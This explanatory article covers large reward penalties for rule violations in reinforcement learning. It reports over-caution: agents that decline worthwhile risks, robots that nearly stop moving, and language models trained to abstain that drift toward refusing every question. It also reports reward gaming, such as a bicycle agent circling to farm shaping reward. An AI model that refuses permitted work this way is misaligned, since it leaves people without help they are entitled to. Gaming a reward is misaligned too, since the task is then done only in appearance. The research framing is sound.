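# Large negative rewards for rule violations: over-caution, gaming, and the comparison with asymmetric belief updating

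## What is a violation penalty, and how does it change what an agent does?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment: it steers a simulated car, moves the joints of a robot, or types commands into a computer. After its actions it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Nobody shows it the right action. Designers who also want the agent to obey a rule often do the simplest thing available, which is to subtract a large number from the reward whenever the agent breaks the rule. That number is the violation penalty, L. (Many papers write λ.)

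A violation penalty reduces the agent's reward when it breaks a rule. The agent can still break the rule, and a well-trained agent will do so whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

An agent chooses actions according to its policy, which sets the probability of each action given the current situation, or state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single drive, and the return is the total reward over the episode. Many methods discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so later penalties count for less. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives 200 steps after the action that caused it counts for about 13 when the agent acts. Exploration means trying actions whose worth the agent does not yet know, usually by choosing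 at random some of the time. An agent that learns only from its own experience has to commit some violations before it can learn from the penalty.

### Two examples

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated vehicle to follow a path that weaves 2.5 metres to either side of a lane's centre. The path deliberately conflicts with a rule that the vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. With a standard learning algorithm and a low penalty for leaving the safe region, the vehicle kept to the rule in 1.8% of test episodes, with a typical sideways error of 0.53 metres from the path. With a high penalty, it kept to the rule in every episode, but the error rose to 1.11 metres. Yun and colleagues' own method, which corrects each action with a safety check computed from the vehicle's equations of motion, was also safe in every episode,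 and its error was 0.53 metres. About half of the high-penalty vehicle's error was therefore unnecessary for safety.

The language-model example comes from *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), in which an agent solves tasks by typing commands to a real computer system. A fixed set of rules checks each command, and training subtracts L for a destructive one, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. The agent still receives a reward for finishing the task. Compared with training on task success alone, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and productive commands rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty can reduce harm, but the model was small and solved only about one task in ten under either scheme, so it is weak evidence about how a penalty affects task completion.

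### Why "reward shaping" is a loose name for this

People often call such penalties reward shaping. In the strict sense, shaping means adding rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when that is possible. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

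F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. An addition of this form leaves the best policy exactly as it was. Any other form may change it, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. The reason for the first half is simple: adding F lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays put.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, uses a bicycle to show how an added reward can go wrong. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so a round trip of one move each way gains 1, and the agent does best by repeating it forever. Suppose instead that the designer assigns a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, and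 rewards the agent for changes in potential. The agent then gains an extra 3 for moving forward and loses an extra 3 for moving back, so the round trip loses 2, as it did without the added reward. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of a learning agent that rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

A violation penalty cannot take the potential-based form and still discourage violations. That form would set Φ = −L in the forbidden states. The agent would lose L on entering and (ignoring discounting) regain L on leaving, so breaking the rule would not reduce its total reward. Designers omit the reward for leaving because they want the penalty to change which policy is best.

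In practice, most successful robotics work uses direct shaping terms with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on self-driving and found shaping in 13. They examined eight of those closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether those terms changed the best policy. A collision is bad in itself, so a penalty equal to the harm it does belongs in the true reward, but a penalty for changing lanes, which one of the reviewed papers used, is only a hint about how to drive that is sometimes wrong.

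### The action threshold

Suppose an agent can either act or do nothing. A clean action earns g, a violation costs L, and doing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that acting ends in a violation, the expected reward from acting is

(1 − p)g − pL.

This is above zero when g > p(g + L), so the agent should act only if

p < g/(g + L).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of L to g, so a penalty of 1,000 is tiny if the reward for finishing the job is a million. With g = 1, the values are as follows.

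| Penalty L | Act only if the probability of violation is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that a violation forfeits the gain. Sometimes the agent keeps the gain, as when a destructive command also finishes the task, and then it should act when p < g/L. This barely changes the threshold when the penalty is large (with g = 1 and L = 99, it is 1.01% instead of 1%). But when L is smaller than g, the agent should act however likely the violation is.

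Work on language models that may decline to answer uses the same formula. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. The model should then answer only when its probability of being right is above L/(1 + L). The paper suggests L = 100 for medical diagnosis, which requires about 99% confidence, and L = 1 for homework help, which requires 50%. Training builds this threshold into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each value of L gives one threshold, so a different penalty for errors generally means retraining or choosing another model.

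Running the calculation backwards shows how much risk a published reward function tolerates, and a penalty that sounds severe can turn out to be far too small. Knox and colleagues did this for nine reward functions from the self-driving literature, using three imaginary drives: the car stays parked, arrives, or crashes halfway. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. Even under the strictest, driving still scores at least as well as staying parked when the car crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road standards hardly apply.

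### What happens when the penalty exceeds the true cost

The opposite mistake, setting the penalty too high, makes an agent over-cautious even if its probability estimates are exact. Suppose a violation does 9 units of damage, but the designer sets L = 99 to be safe. The right risk threshold is 10%, but the agent's is 1%. With L = 9, an action with a 5% risk is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. With L = 99, it is worth 0.95 − 4.95 = −4.00, so the agent declines. More training or better information will not help, because the agent's estimates are already correct.

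The losses can be large and hard to see. Suppose the agent faces many such choices, with risks spread evenly between 0 and 10%. All of them are worth taking given the real damage a violation does, but the agent takes only one in ten. Violations fall by 99%, which looks like a success to anyone who counts only violations. The agent also loses 81% of the value it could have produced, even after subtracting the damage the avoided violations would have done.

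One decent argument for inflating L anyway is that agents do not know the probabilities. If an agent underestimates every risk tenfold, a penalty of 99 makes it stop at a true risk of 10%, which is where it should stop. But this works only if someone knows roughly how far off the agent's estimates are, and in which direction.

### The best policy and the policy that training reaches

The threshold describes the best policy under a given reward, meaning the one with the highest expected return. Training may produce a different policy, because it starts from some initial policy, samples episodes and shifts the policy slightly towards whatever did better. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), for instance, proves that a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy as safe as the designer likes, but this does not guarantee that a learner will find that policy.

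A well-known textbook exercise shows how exploration alone can change the route an agent learns. The agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. The shortest route runs along the edge, but an agent that moves at random a tenth of the time sometimes falls from it. One standard learning method still learns the edge route. Another takes the random moves into account and learns a longer detour, which earns more reward while the random moves continue but less once they stop.

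Heavy penalties can widen the gap. A beginner is likely to crash, so under a large collision penalty its best available choice is to stay parked. Knox and colleagues discuss the worry that it then gets stuck there, although a competent driver under the same reward would do better by driving. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty coefficients can also make the estimated direction of improvement noisier and lead to overly conservative behaviour. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a language model trained with the 1, 0, −L reward drifts towards refusing every question, including those that, by the formula, it is confident enough to answer.

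In the lane-keeping tests, neither the vehicle trained with the high penalty nor the one trained with Yun and colleagues' own method broke the rule, but the second followed the path more closely in position, speed and heading. Neither incurred a penalty, so the second would have scored higher even under the first one's reward. That reward did not favour the first vehicle's extra caution, so lowering L is not obviously the right fix. An over-cautious agent may have the wrong penalty, or it may have a reasonable penalty but training that didn't reach the best policy for it, and its behaviour alone often doesn't show which.

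A designer can make an agent cautious through its reward, a constraint, or its beliefs. A violation penalty changes the reward, while a constraint limits violations separately from the reward. In ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, a simulated robot must walk forward while keeping its average motor torque under a fixed cap. A designer can change the agent's beliefs by pushing its estimate of p upwards, for example through asymmetric belief updating, in which the estimate moves further after bad news than after good.

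## How large must a penalty be to prevent violations?

The action threshold, g/(g + L), shrinks as L grows but never reaches zero, so an agent facing any finite penalty will still take a small enough risk for a reward. But in some tasks, chance plays no part and the agent can find a course of action that avoids violations for good. A finite penalty is then enough to prevent violations altogether, and there is a formula for how large it must be.

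### When the agent can always avoid failure

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car ten metres from a wall at 100 km/h has not crashed yet, but it can no longer stop in time. In the paper, the viability kernel is the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. A policy is safe if it never leaves the kernel when it starts inside.

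The designer wants to find the safe policy with the highest return, but usually sets up the penalised problem instead, in which the agent may do anything and loses L when it fails. Massiani and colleagues worked out when the two problems have the same solutions.

They compare the value of being inside the kernel with the value of being outside it. A policy that stays inside never incurs the penalty, so its return doesn't depend on L. Outside, failure is certain, and they assume it happens within at most T steps. Every path from there therefore incurs a discounted penalty of at least γ^T L, so raising L can make the value of being outside arbitrarily low. At some finite L, the highest value outside the kernel falls below the lowest value inside, and for any larger L it is never better to leave. Raising L further lowers only the value of states that the best policy never visits, so that policy's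 return doesn't change.

For a task that runs in discrete steps, the best policy is safe whenever

L > [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + d/γ − V] / γ^T

Here R is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, so the first term is the most an agent could collect on its way to failure. V is the lowest value of any state inside the kernel under the best safe policy. The small correction d is the highest immediate reward for a step that leaves the kernel or starts outside it, minus the lowest for a step that stays inside. Dividing by γ^T offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives late.

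That last factor can outweigh all the others, as one of the paper's examples shows. A robot drives on a shelf and loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest without losing anything. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, then hits the floor, breaks and receives a penalty of L. The robot needs 5 units of time to cross the shelf, and rewards lose about 63% of their weight with each unit of delay. If the fall lasts 1 unit, L must be at least about 4.4 to keep the robot on the shelf. If it lasts 3 units, L must be about 39, and if it lasts 5, about 295. A longer fall does no more harm, but the penalty arrives later, so a short-sighted agent gives it little weight. The obvious remedy is to penalize the agent at the first point of no return. If the robot received the penalty and the episode ended as it crossed the edge, a penalty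 of 1 would be enough.

The rewards for the task itself matter about as much. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at the right distance, any positive penalty made the best policy safe. When they instead gave it 1 per step for being near the right distance at any speed, it could earn reward while moving too fast to avoid failure, and the penalty had to rise to 111. A third reward function, which subtracted reward for speed and thruster use, needed a penalty of 136 because it made safe states less rewarding. The failures were the same, and equally bad, in all three cases. So a designer can't work out the necessary penalty from the seriousness of the violation, and may do better to fix the task reward than to keep raising L.

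### What the proof leaves open

The main result covers only deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to systems with random disturbances, as long as there are states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to lead the agent away from the best policy.

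Penalties also work poorly when the designer is willing to accept some risk. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns 1 and then leads to failure. The designer allows the risky action one time in ten. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always takes the risky action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. (It takes 10 to cancel a reward of 1 because failure comes a step later and the discount is steep.) At exactly 10, every mix of the two actions scores the same, including always taking the risky one, so no value of L singles out the policy the designer wanted.

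Many current algorithms also give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, which helps it explore. The size of this bonus is called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* extends the proof to such agents, but with a weaker guarantee. The best policy now gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. A large enough penalty can push the probability of each fatal action below any limit the designer picks, but that limit applies to each decision separately. If every step offers one fatal action with a probability of one in a thousand, the agent has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps.

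The penalty also has to grow with the temperature. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the fatal one is worth 10 less, counting the penalty. The agent picks the fatal action about once in 22,000 decisions at a temperature of 1, but 12% of the time at a temperature of 5. A designer can avoid this problem by training the agent with random choices and then deploying a version that always takes its most likely action, since that action is always safe once the penalty exceeds some finite size.

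In practice, the most important assumption is exact optimisation. The proof treats the value of each state as a separate number, but a neural network computes all of them from the same weights, so changing the values outside the kernel can also change the values inside it. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold in this case and leave the question open. They also suggest choosing the smallest penalty that suffices, because very large ones can cause numerical problems and poor exploration.

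Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) have since made some progress. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, they prove that a training method with a penalty reaches a nearly optimal policy, even though the policy is a function of adjustable weights. Their penalty grows with the square of the violation, and they guarantee that the expected violation is small, not that it is zero. The proof covers agents that explore as widely as possible in an environment with finitely many states, which is a simpler setting than the one a robot or a car operates in.

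### When chance can cause a violation

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance from the start. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible, which may still be well above zero. Their Minmax penalty is the reward that an agent should receive at an unsafe ending, in place of the usual one:

min{Rmin, (Rmin − Rmax) D/C}

Rmin and Rmax are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards for a step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected number of steps to finish, over all states and all policies that eventually finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its probability of avoiding an unsafe ending. For each pair of policies, there is a state in which this probability differs most between the two, and C is the smallest of these largest differences over all pairs. It is 1 in a deterministic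 task and falls towards 0 as outcomes depend more on chance.

Breaking the rule can raise the agent's return, excluding the penalty, by at most D(Rmax − Rmin), the gap between the best and worst rewards multiplied by the longest expected run length. Switching to a safer policy lowers the probability of an unsafe ending by at least C, which reduces the expected penalty by at least C times its size. If the penalty is larger than D(Rmax − Rmin)/C, the safer policy therefore has a higher expected return.

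The smallest example is the chain-walk. From the starting square, one action leads straight to an unsafe ending and the other leads to a middle square, one step from the goal. Each step normally earns −1, so the safe route earns −2 in total. If the unsafe ending also earns −1, the agent does best to go straight there. The safe route becomes better when the reward for the unsafe ending drops below −2. The formula gives the same threshold, with D = 2, C = 1, Rmin = −1 and Rmax = 0.

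In a version with chance, the first action takes the agent to the other square with probability s, and each attempt to move from the middle square to the goal also fails with probability s and has to be repeated. Either first action can lead to either square, so the best policy is to choose the action more likely to reach the better one. The agent gets a reward of −1 for entering the middle square and an average total of −1/(1 − s) for getting from there to the goal, so the best policy switches when the reward for the unsafe ending falls below −1 − 1/(1 − s).

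| Slip probability s | Minmax penalty | Reward at which the best policy switches | Lowest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | 0% |
| 0.1 | −2.5 | −2.11 | 10% |
| 0.25 | −4 | −2.33 | 25% |
| 0.4 | −10 | −2.67 | 40% |

In an example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues with s = 0.25, a reward of −3 at the unsafe ending already produces the safest possible policy, although their formula gives −4. This contradicts their claim that the formula is exact, meaning that any milder penalty gives an unsafe policy. It is better to read the Minmax penalty as a value that is large enough, and sometimes much larger than necessary. As the last column shows, the agent with s = 0.25 still fails a quarter of the time under the safest policy, and raising the penalty to a million would not change that.

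They then studied learning in a small grid with a goal, a patch of lava and a wall. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 per step, and a random action replaces its chosen one a quarter of the time. They varied the reward for entering the lava from 0 down to −5. With small penalties, the agent settled on unsafe policies and its episodes ended early because it fell into the lava. Large penalties made it safer but slowed its learning, so they can do harm even though they don't make the best policy worse. When the agent estimated the penalty for itself as it learned, the result was a reasonable compromise.

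The formula applies only when a violation ends the episode, and it treats all violations as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase and hitting a baby should not carry the same penalty.

### How much risk did published driving rewards allow?

Every car trip carries some risk of a crash. If staying parked is an option, a penalty large enough to minimise the probability of a crash will keep the car parked. The designer of a driving agent therefore has to decide how much risk a trip is worth, and then check that the reward function reflects that trade-off.

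Knox and colleagues ran two such checks. The simpler one compares only the returns for crashing halfway and for staying parked, and seven of the nine published reward functions failed it by scoring the crash higher. The other check adds a third return, for a car that arrives, and uses all three to find the reward function's indifference point. This is the crash probability p at which setting off and staying parked are worth the same:

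G(parked) = (1 − p) G(arrives) + p G(crashes)

This is the same calculation as for the action threshold, but applied to whole drives instead of single actions. They convert the result into a distance, which is easier to judge. At the indifference point, the car completes (1 − p)/p trips for every crash and crashes halfway through another, so it drives ((1 − p)/p + 0.5) times the trip length per crash.

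Suppose that a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 on arrival, a crash earns −90 and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability of a crash, p, is 10% per trip, so driving is favoured as long as the car covers more than 95 kilometres per crash. Crashing that often is terrible driving, even though a penalty nine times the reward for arriving looks harsh. To raise the threshold to a million kilometres per crash, the reward for a crash would have to be about −1,000,000.

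For the seven reward functions that failed the simpler check, no crash probability is high enough to make staying parked the better choice. The other two favor staying parked once crashes become frequent enough, but even the stricter one would accept crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenage driver has them. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the police-reported rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, to account for the added risk of being legally drunk. The comparison is rough, but better crash statistics are unlikely to close a gap that large.

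The penalties were probably this low because low penalties made training easier. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the numbers by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. A designer working this way will tend to lower a collision penalty that stops the car from learning to drive, whether or not the lower figure reflects how bad a collision is.

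Knox and colleagues address the worry that a realistic collision penalty will leave a beginner stuck staying parked. The largest penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it currently drives, so a penalty chosen to suit a beginner would have to rise as the learner improves. But a reward function is supposed to describe the task, which does not change when the driver gets better. They suggest giving the agent a decent driving policy to start from, or starting with a low collision penalty and raising it step by step to its true value. Because the second approach ends with the true penalty, the early leniency does not affect which policy is best. Both suggestions are sensible, but Knox and colleagues did not test either and list the demonstration as future work.

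They also suggest finding the true value by stating every reward in money. The US Department of Transportation put the value of preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 to the passenger, and a fatal crash is the only thing that can go wrong, the car should set off only if the probability of a crash is below about 1 in 580,000. People can argue about either dollar figure more easily than about a penalty of 90 units, which nobody can relate to anything.

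### Why a network can forget a danger it has learned to avoid

A penalty that is large enough in theory can still stop working partway through training. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) gave the classic explanation in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They studied agents that use a neural network to estimate the future reward from each action. These agents train on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience in which new records replace the oldest.

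While the agent still crashes often, the buffer holds many records of crashes, and training on them keeps the network's estimates for dangerous actions low. As the agent learns to avoid crashing, those records gradually drop out and no longer keep the estimates low. The same weights produce all the estimates, so training on safe situations also changes the estimates for dangerous actions. Eventually one rises enough that the agent tries the action again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Making L larger doesn't help much, because a penalty that is missing from the training data has no effect at any size. Keeping every record forever only slows the process, since crashes become a smaller and smaller share of the total.

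Lipton and colleagues built a very easy game to show this. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The right policy is to climb to a certain height and then step back. Their agent learned this quickly, but with more training it began always moving uphill and fell. The agent also kept failing at a constant rate in a standard exercise where it balances a pole on a cart. In both games, though, the only penalty for a catastrophe was the reward lost when the episode ended. The results are good evidence of forgetting, but they don't directly test a large explicit penalty.

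Saunders, Sastry and colleagues ran that test in *Trial without Error* (2017). Their agent played the video game Pong with an added rule that its paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. They set the penalty higher than the most reward the agent could get in a whole episode, so no gain from breaking the rule could outweigh it. A human also blocked every violation during the first hours of training. After that, the agent mostly kept to the rule, but its violations levelled off at a low rate instead of stopping.

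To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained agent attempted violations, which a separate program blocked. They compared an agent that kept learning with one with frozen weights. They also compared an agent that chose its actions partly at random with one that always took the action to which it gave the highest probability.

| Attempted violations per episode | Still learning | Weights frozen |
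|---|---|---|
| Chooses partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, so random slips can't be the main cause. Freezing the weights cut attempts by three quarters in one case and to zero in the other. In the agent that kept learning, the probability of a forbidden move swung between one in a billion and 30%, long after it had mastered the game. The experiment tested only one simple rule in one old game, but it isolates the cause well, and the penalty was large enough by any of the standards above.

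Lipton and colleagues propose keeping the memory of danger in a second network, the fear model, which they train to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It has its own permanent store of dangerous states, and half of its training examples always come from there. The agent loses reward in proportion to the fear model's estimate, so a small penalty for getting close reminds it of the danger without a crash. On the hill, agents with a fear model stopped falling off for good after at most 14 falls. Lipton and colleagues also found that training was more stable when they raised the penalty gradually, much as Knox and colleagues later suggested for collisions. But in Seaquest, a submarine game, the fear model raised the score and left the rate of catastrophes about the same. They also tried simply replaying catastrophes more often, which did not help.

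More recent work shows that forgetting is still a problem, although this work mostly concerns whole tasks rather than penalties. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated car that learned one kind of parking and then others. With a replay buffer of a million steps, it kept the first skill until about step 1.25 million, when new data was replacing the old, which fits Lipton and colleagues' explanation. Two other learning methods in the same tests forgot sooner. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports that current methods for safe learning tend to forget heavily when conditions change. Replaying old experience gave the lowest final reward of the methods tested there, apparently because it interfered with learning the current task.

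Freezing an agent's weights protects it only until someone trains it again, and developers often train language models further. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), two language models first learned through rewards to respond safely to harmful requests. Further training on ordinary instructions then eroded that behaviour. Modifying the reward training to make the behaviour less sensitive to later weight changes preserved more of it.

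## Why do agents under large penalties stop attempting the task?

An agent can obey almost any rule by doing nothing. For example, a robot that never moves never overheats its motors. If a designer keeps raising the penalty L until violations stop, the agent may stop attempting the task, even if it could have learned to do it safely. This can happen because the agent is still too unskilled for the task to be worth the risk, because training settles too early, or because the penalty is so rare and large that it is hard to learn from.

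### A clumsy agent may be right to stop

Suppose an agent has to take five steps beside a hazard to reach a goal worth 10. It can also stay where it is and earn nothing. On each step it slips with probability s, and a slip costs L and ends the trip. The average value of a trip is

V(s) = 10(1 − s)^5 − L[1 − (1 − s)^5]

| Chance of slipping per step | Value of a trip with L = 20 | Value of a trip with L = 200 |
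|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1 | −10.2 |
| 1% | 8.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |

A beginner that slips on 2% of its steps should make the trip when L is 20 and stay put when L is 200. When L is 200, the trip becomes worthwhile only once the agent slips on fewer than about 0.97% of its steps.

Practice might get it there, but each practice trip loses 10 on average. If 100 trips were enough to bring the slip rate down to 0.1%, the agent would lose about 1,000 in total and then earn it back in about 114 more trips. That is worthwhile for an agent that will make thousands of trips, but standard training methods don't take those later gains into account. They shift the agent towards whatever earns more per episode at its present level of skill, which for this beginner is staying put.

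Exploration can keep a capable agent in the same position. If it acts at random 8% of the time, and a quarter of random actions beside the hazard cause a slip, it will slip on 2% of its steps there, however good its judgement is. This agent needs less random behaviour near the hazard rather than more training.

### Training can settle on inaction before skill develops

Training changes both how often the agent sets off and how often it slips when it does. If it sets off with probability q, its average return is q × V(s). Training raises q when V(s) is positive and lowers it when V(s) is negative. It also lowers s, but at a rate proportional to q, because the agent learns to walk carefully only on the trips it makes. With L = 200, the beginner starts at V(s) = −10, so q falls and the agent gets less practice. By the time it sets off in only one episode out of a hundred, it has almost stopped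 learning to walk.

A large penalty does give the agent a much stronger incentive to walk carefully on each trip. Cutting the slip rate from 2% to 1% raises a trip's expected reward by 1.4 when L is 20 and by 9.9 when L is 200. But this only helps the heavily penalised agent if its slip rate drops below 0.97% before it stops setting off. It may well stop first, because staying put is easier to learn than walking carefully.

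Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) make a similar argument about simulated robots in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. A robot earns more reward from its task as training goes on, so a fixed penalty is largest relative to that reward at the start. They suggest that the robot may then learn only to avoid the penalty and quickly settle on a poor policy. They offer this to explain their results but did not test it separately.

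An agent that stops attempting the task also stops collecting evidence about what an attempt is worth. Its estimate may date from when it was less skilled, and without new attempts it can't correct the estimate. Researchers call this the hot stove effect.

### A rare, large penalty is hard to learn from

Even a skilled agent can get misleading feedback. Suppose the agent slips on 0.1% of its steps and L is 200, so a trip returns 9 on average. Training estimates that average from batches of 20 trips. About nine batches in ten contain no slip and average 10. Most of the others contain one slip, which lowers their average to −0.5. After such a batch, training pushes the agent towards staying put, even though it walks well. With L = 20, a batch with one slip would still average 8.5.

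A larger penalty therefore requires much more data. The agent needs roughly 80 trips to estimate the value of a beginner's trip to within about 1 when L is 20, and roughly 3,800 when L is 200. The number of trips grows with the square of the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which widens from 30 to 210. Many agents also train a network to predict future reward by minimising squared error. An unexpected loss of 200 then counts a hundred times as much as an unexpected loss of 20, and one slip can distort the network's predictions for situations unrelated to the hazard.

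There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. *CSPO* warns about noisy training but does not measure the effect. In the lava experiment by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, large penalties slowed learning, which is consistent with the mechanism, but the agent could also have learned more slowly because it practised less.

### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots for a million steps each. The robots earned reward mainly for moving, but were supposed to keep average torque below 25% to spare their motors. At every step, training subtracted L times the torque from the reward. They tried four fixed values of L and one that adjusted itself during training. With the smallest nonzero L, 0.00001, all six robots exceeded the limit. The table gives the reward for the other settings, with average torque in brackets.

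| Robot | No penalty | L = 0.1 | L = 100 | Self-adjusting L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94 (30.4%) | 17 (32.8%) | 12 (2.4%) | 73 (24.0%) |
| Half-cheetah | 2,990 (37.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | −2.4 (13.9%) | 1,547 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1,313 (36.7%) | 1,012 (16.6%) | 957 (16.7%) | 1,032 (15.2%) |
| Hopper | 2,611 (31.5%) | 866 (15.7%) | 329 (14.3%) | 1,139 (26.0%) |
| Walker | 3,364 (24.6%) | 824 (13.6%) | 266 (17.8%) | 592 (25.2%) |
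| Humanoid | 617 (28.6%) | 1,152 (28.5%) | 119 (30.5%) | 606 (24.3%) |

The swimmer with L = 100 came closest to doing nothing, using 2.4% torque. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, earned no reward under either large penalty but used 14% torque. Tessler and colleagues measured the robots during training, when their actions include random variation, so part of that torque may be noise.

Even a penalty of 100 reduced the ant's reward by only about a quarter, but the ants that stayed within the torque limit may all have been standing still. In the standard version of this task, the ant gets a bonus of 1 per step for staying upright, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a motionless ant would score about 1,000. Every ant within the limit scored close to that, including the one with the self-adjusting penalty.

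The hopper and the walker lost about 90% of their reward under the largest penalty but kept using their motors, so they performed poorly rather than stopping. The humanoid had the worst result. With L = 100, its reward fell by four fifths and its torque rose slightly, so the large penalty hurt its performance without making it follow the rule.

A clearer case of giving up comes from SafeLife, a set of game worlds in which patterns of cells grow and die by rules based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent has a task and receives a penalty for disturbing other patterns along the way. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports that when the task was to remove certain patterns, agents earned high rewards under small penalties, and the exact size hardly mattered. Above about 0.35, reward dropped quickly and side effects soon fell to almost nothing. Performance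 got worse before safety got better, so no value in between gave a good compromise.

Other agents had to create patterns in marked squares. They could earn a fair amount of reward or cause few side effects, but no agent did both. Their overall score was

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − steps/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0. Every trained agent kept attempting the task and scored less. This is good evidence that inaction can be the best policy available to an unskilled agent, but it doesn't show that a penalty causes inaction.

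Weights & Biases made the agents fairly short-sighted, with a discount factor of γ = 0.97, so that they would keep creating patterns at all. Exploring agents usually destroyed their new patterns by accident soon after making them. A far-sighted agent would weigh that loss as heavily as the gain, and so wouldn't create the pattern.

In a navigation task, the agent could reach the exit through fragile patterns or through robust ones that recover when disturbed. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the side effects remained substantial, and the agent did not learn to reliably choose the robust route under any penalty. A penalty can signal that an action was wrong, but the agent still has to work out what it should have done instead.

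Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, tried penalties of 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10 in two environments. In the first, an agent crosses a grid with 18 pits to reach a goal worth 100, and its average cost per run must stay below 2, which allows for about one pit. Penalties of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well. In the second, a car on a four-lane highway must limit the time it spends speeding in the right-hand lane, and only a penalty of 1 worked well. With larger penalties, the car behaved almost as if the limit applied to every drive, although the rule restricted only the average.

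The size of the rewards probably explains the difference. Jiang and colleagues subtract L times the total cost of any run that exceeds the limit. A run through three pits costs at most 4.5, so it loses at most 45 under the largest penalty (L = 10), less than half the value of the goal. On the highway the limit is 8, so a drive that exceeds it loses more than 40 when L is 5, while a whole drive earns only about 20 under the reward settings they list. The car became overly cautious on the highway, but there is no sign that it gave up driving.

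Jiang and colleagues also had agents try to cross a square with a puddle in the middle. One of their two learning methods always stayed within the limit but never reached the goal. The other used the same kind of penalty but also screened each action for its expected cost, and it reached the goal, so the penalty alone can't explain the first method's failure.

*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tests the widest range of penalties, with eight values from 0.00001 to 100, on five simulated robots with a torque limit of 40%. It builds on a method that keeps a population of policies, breeds from those that earn the most reward, and trains a further agent on the whole population's experience. The penalty applies only to that agent. Penalties of 1 or more usually reduced both violations and reward, and no single value suited every robot. These results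 also show lower reward rather than inaction.

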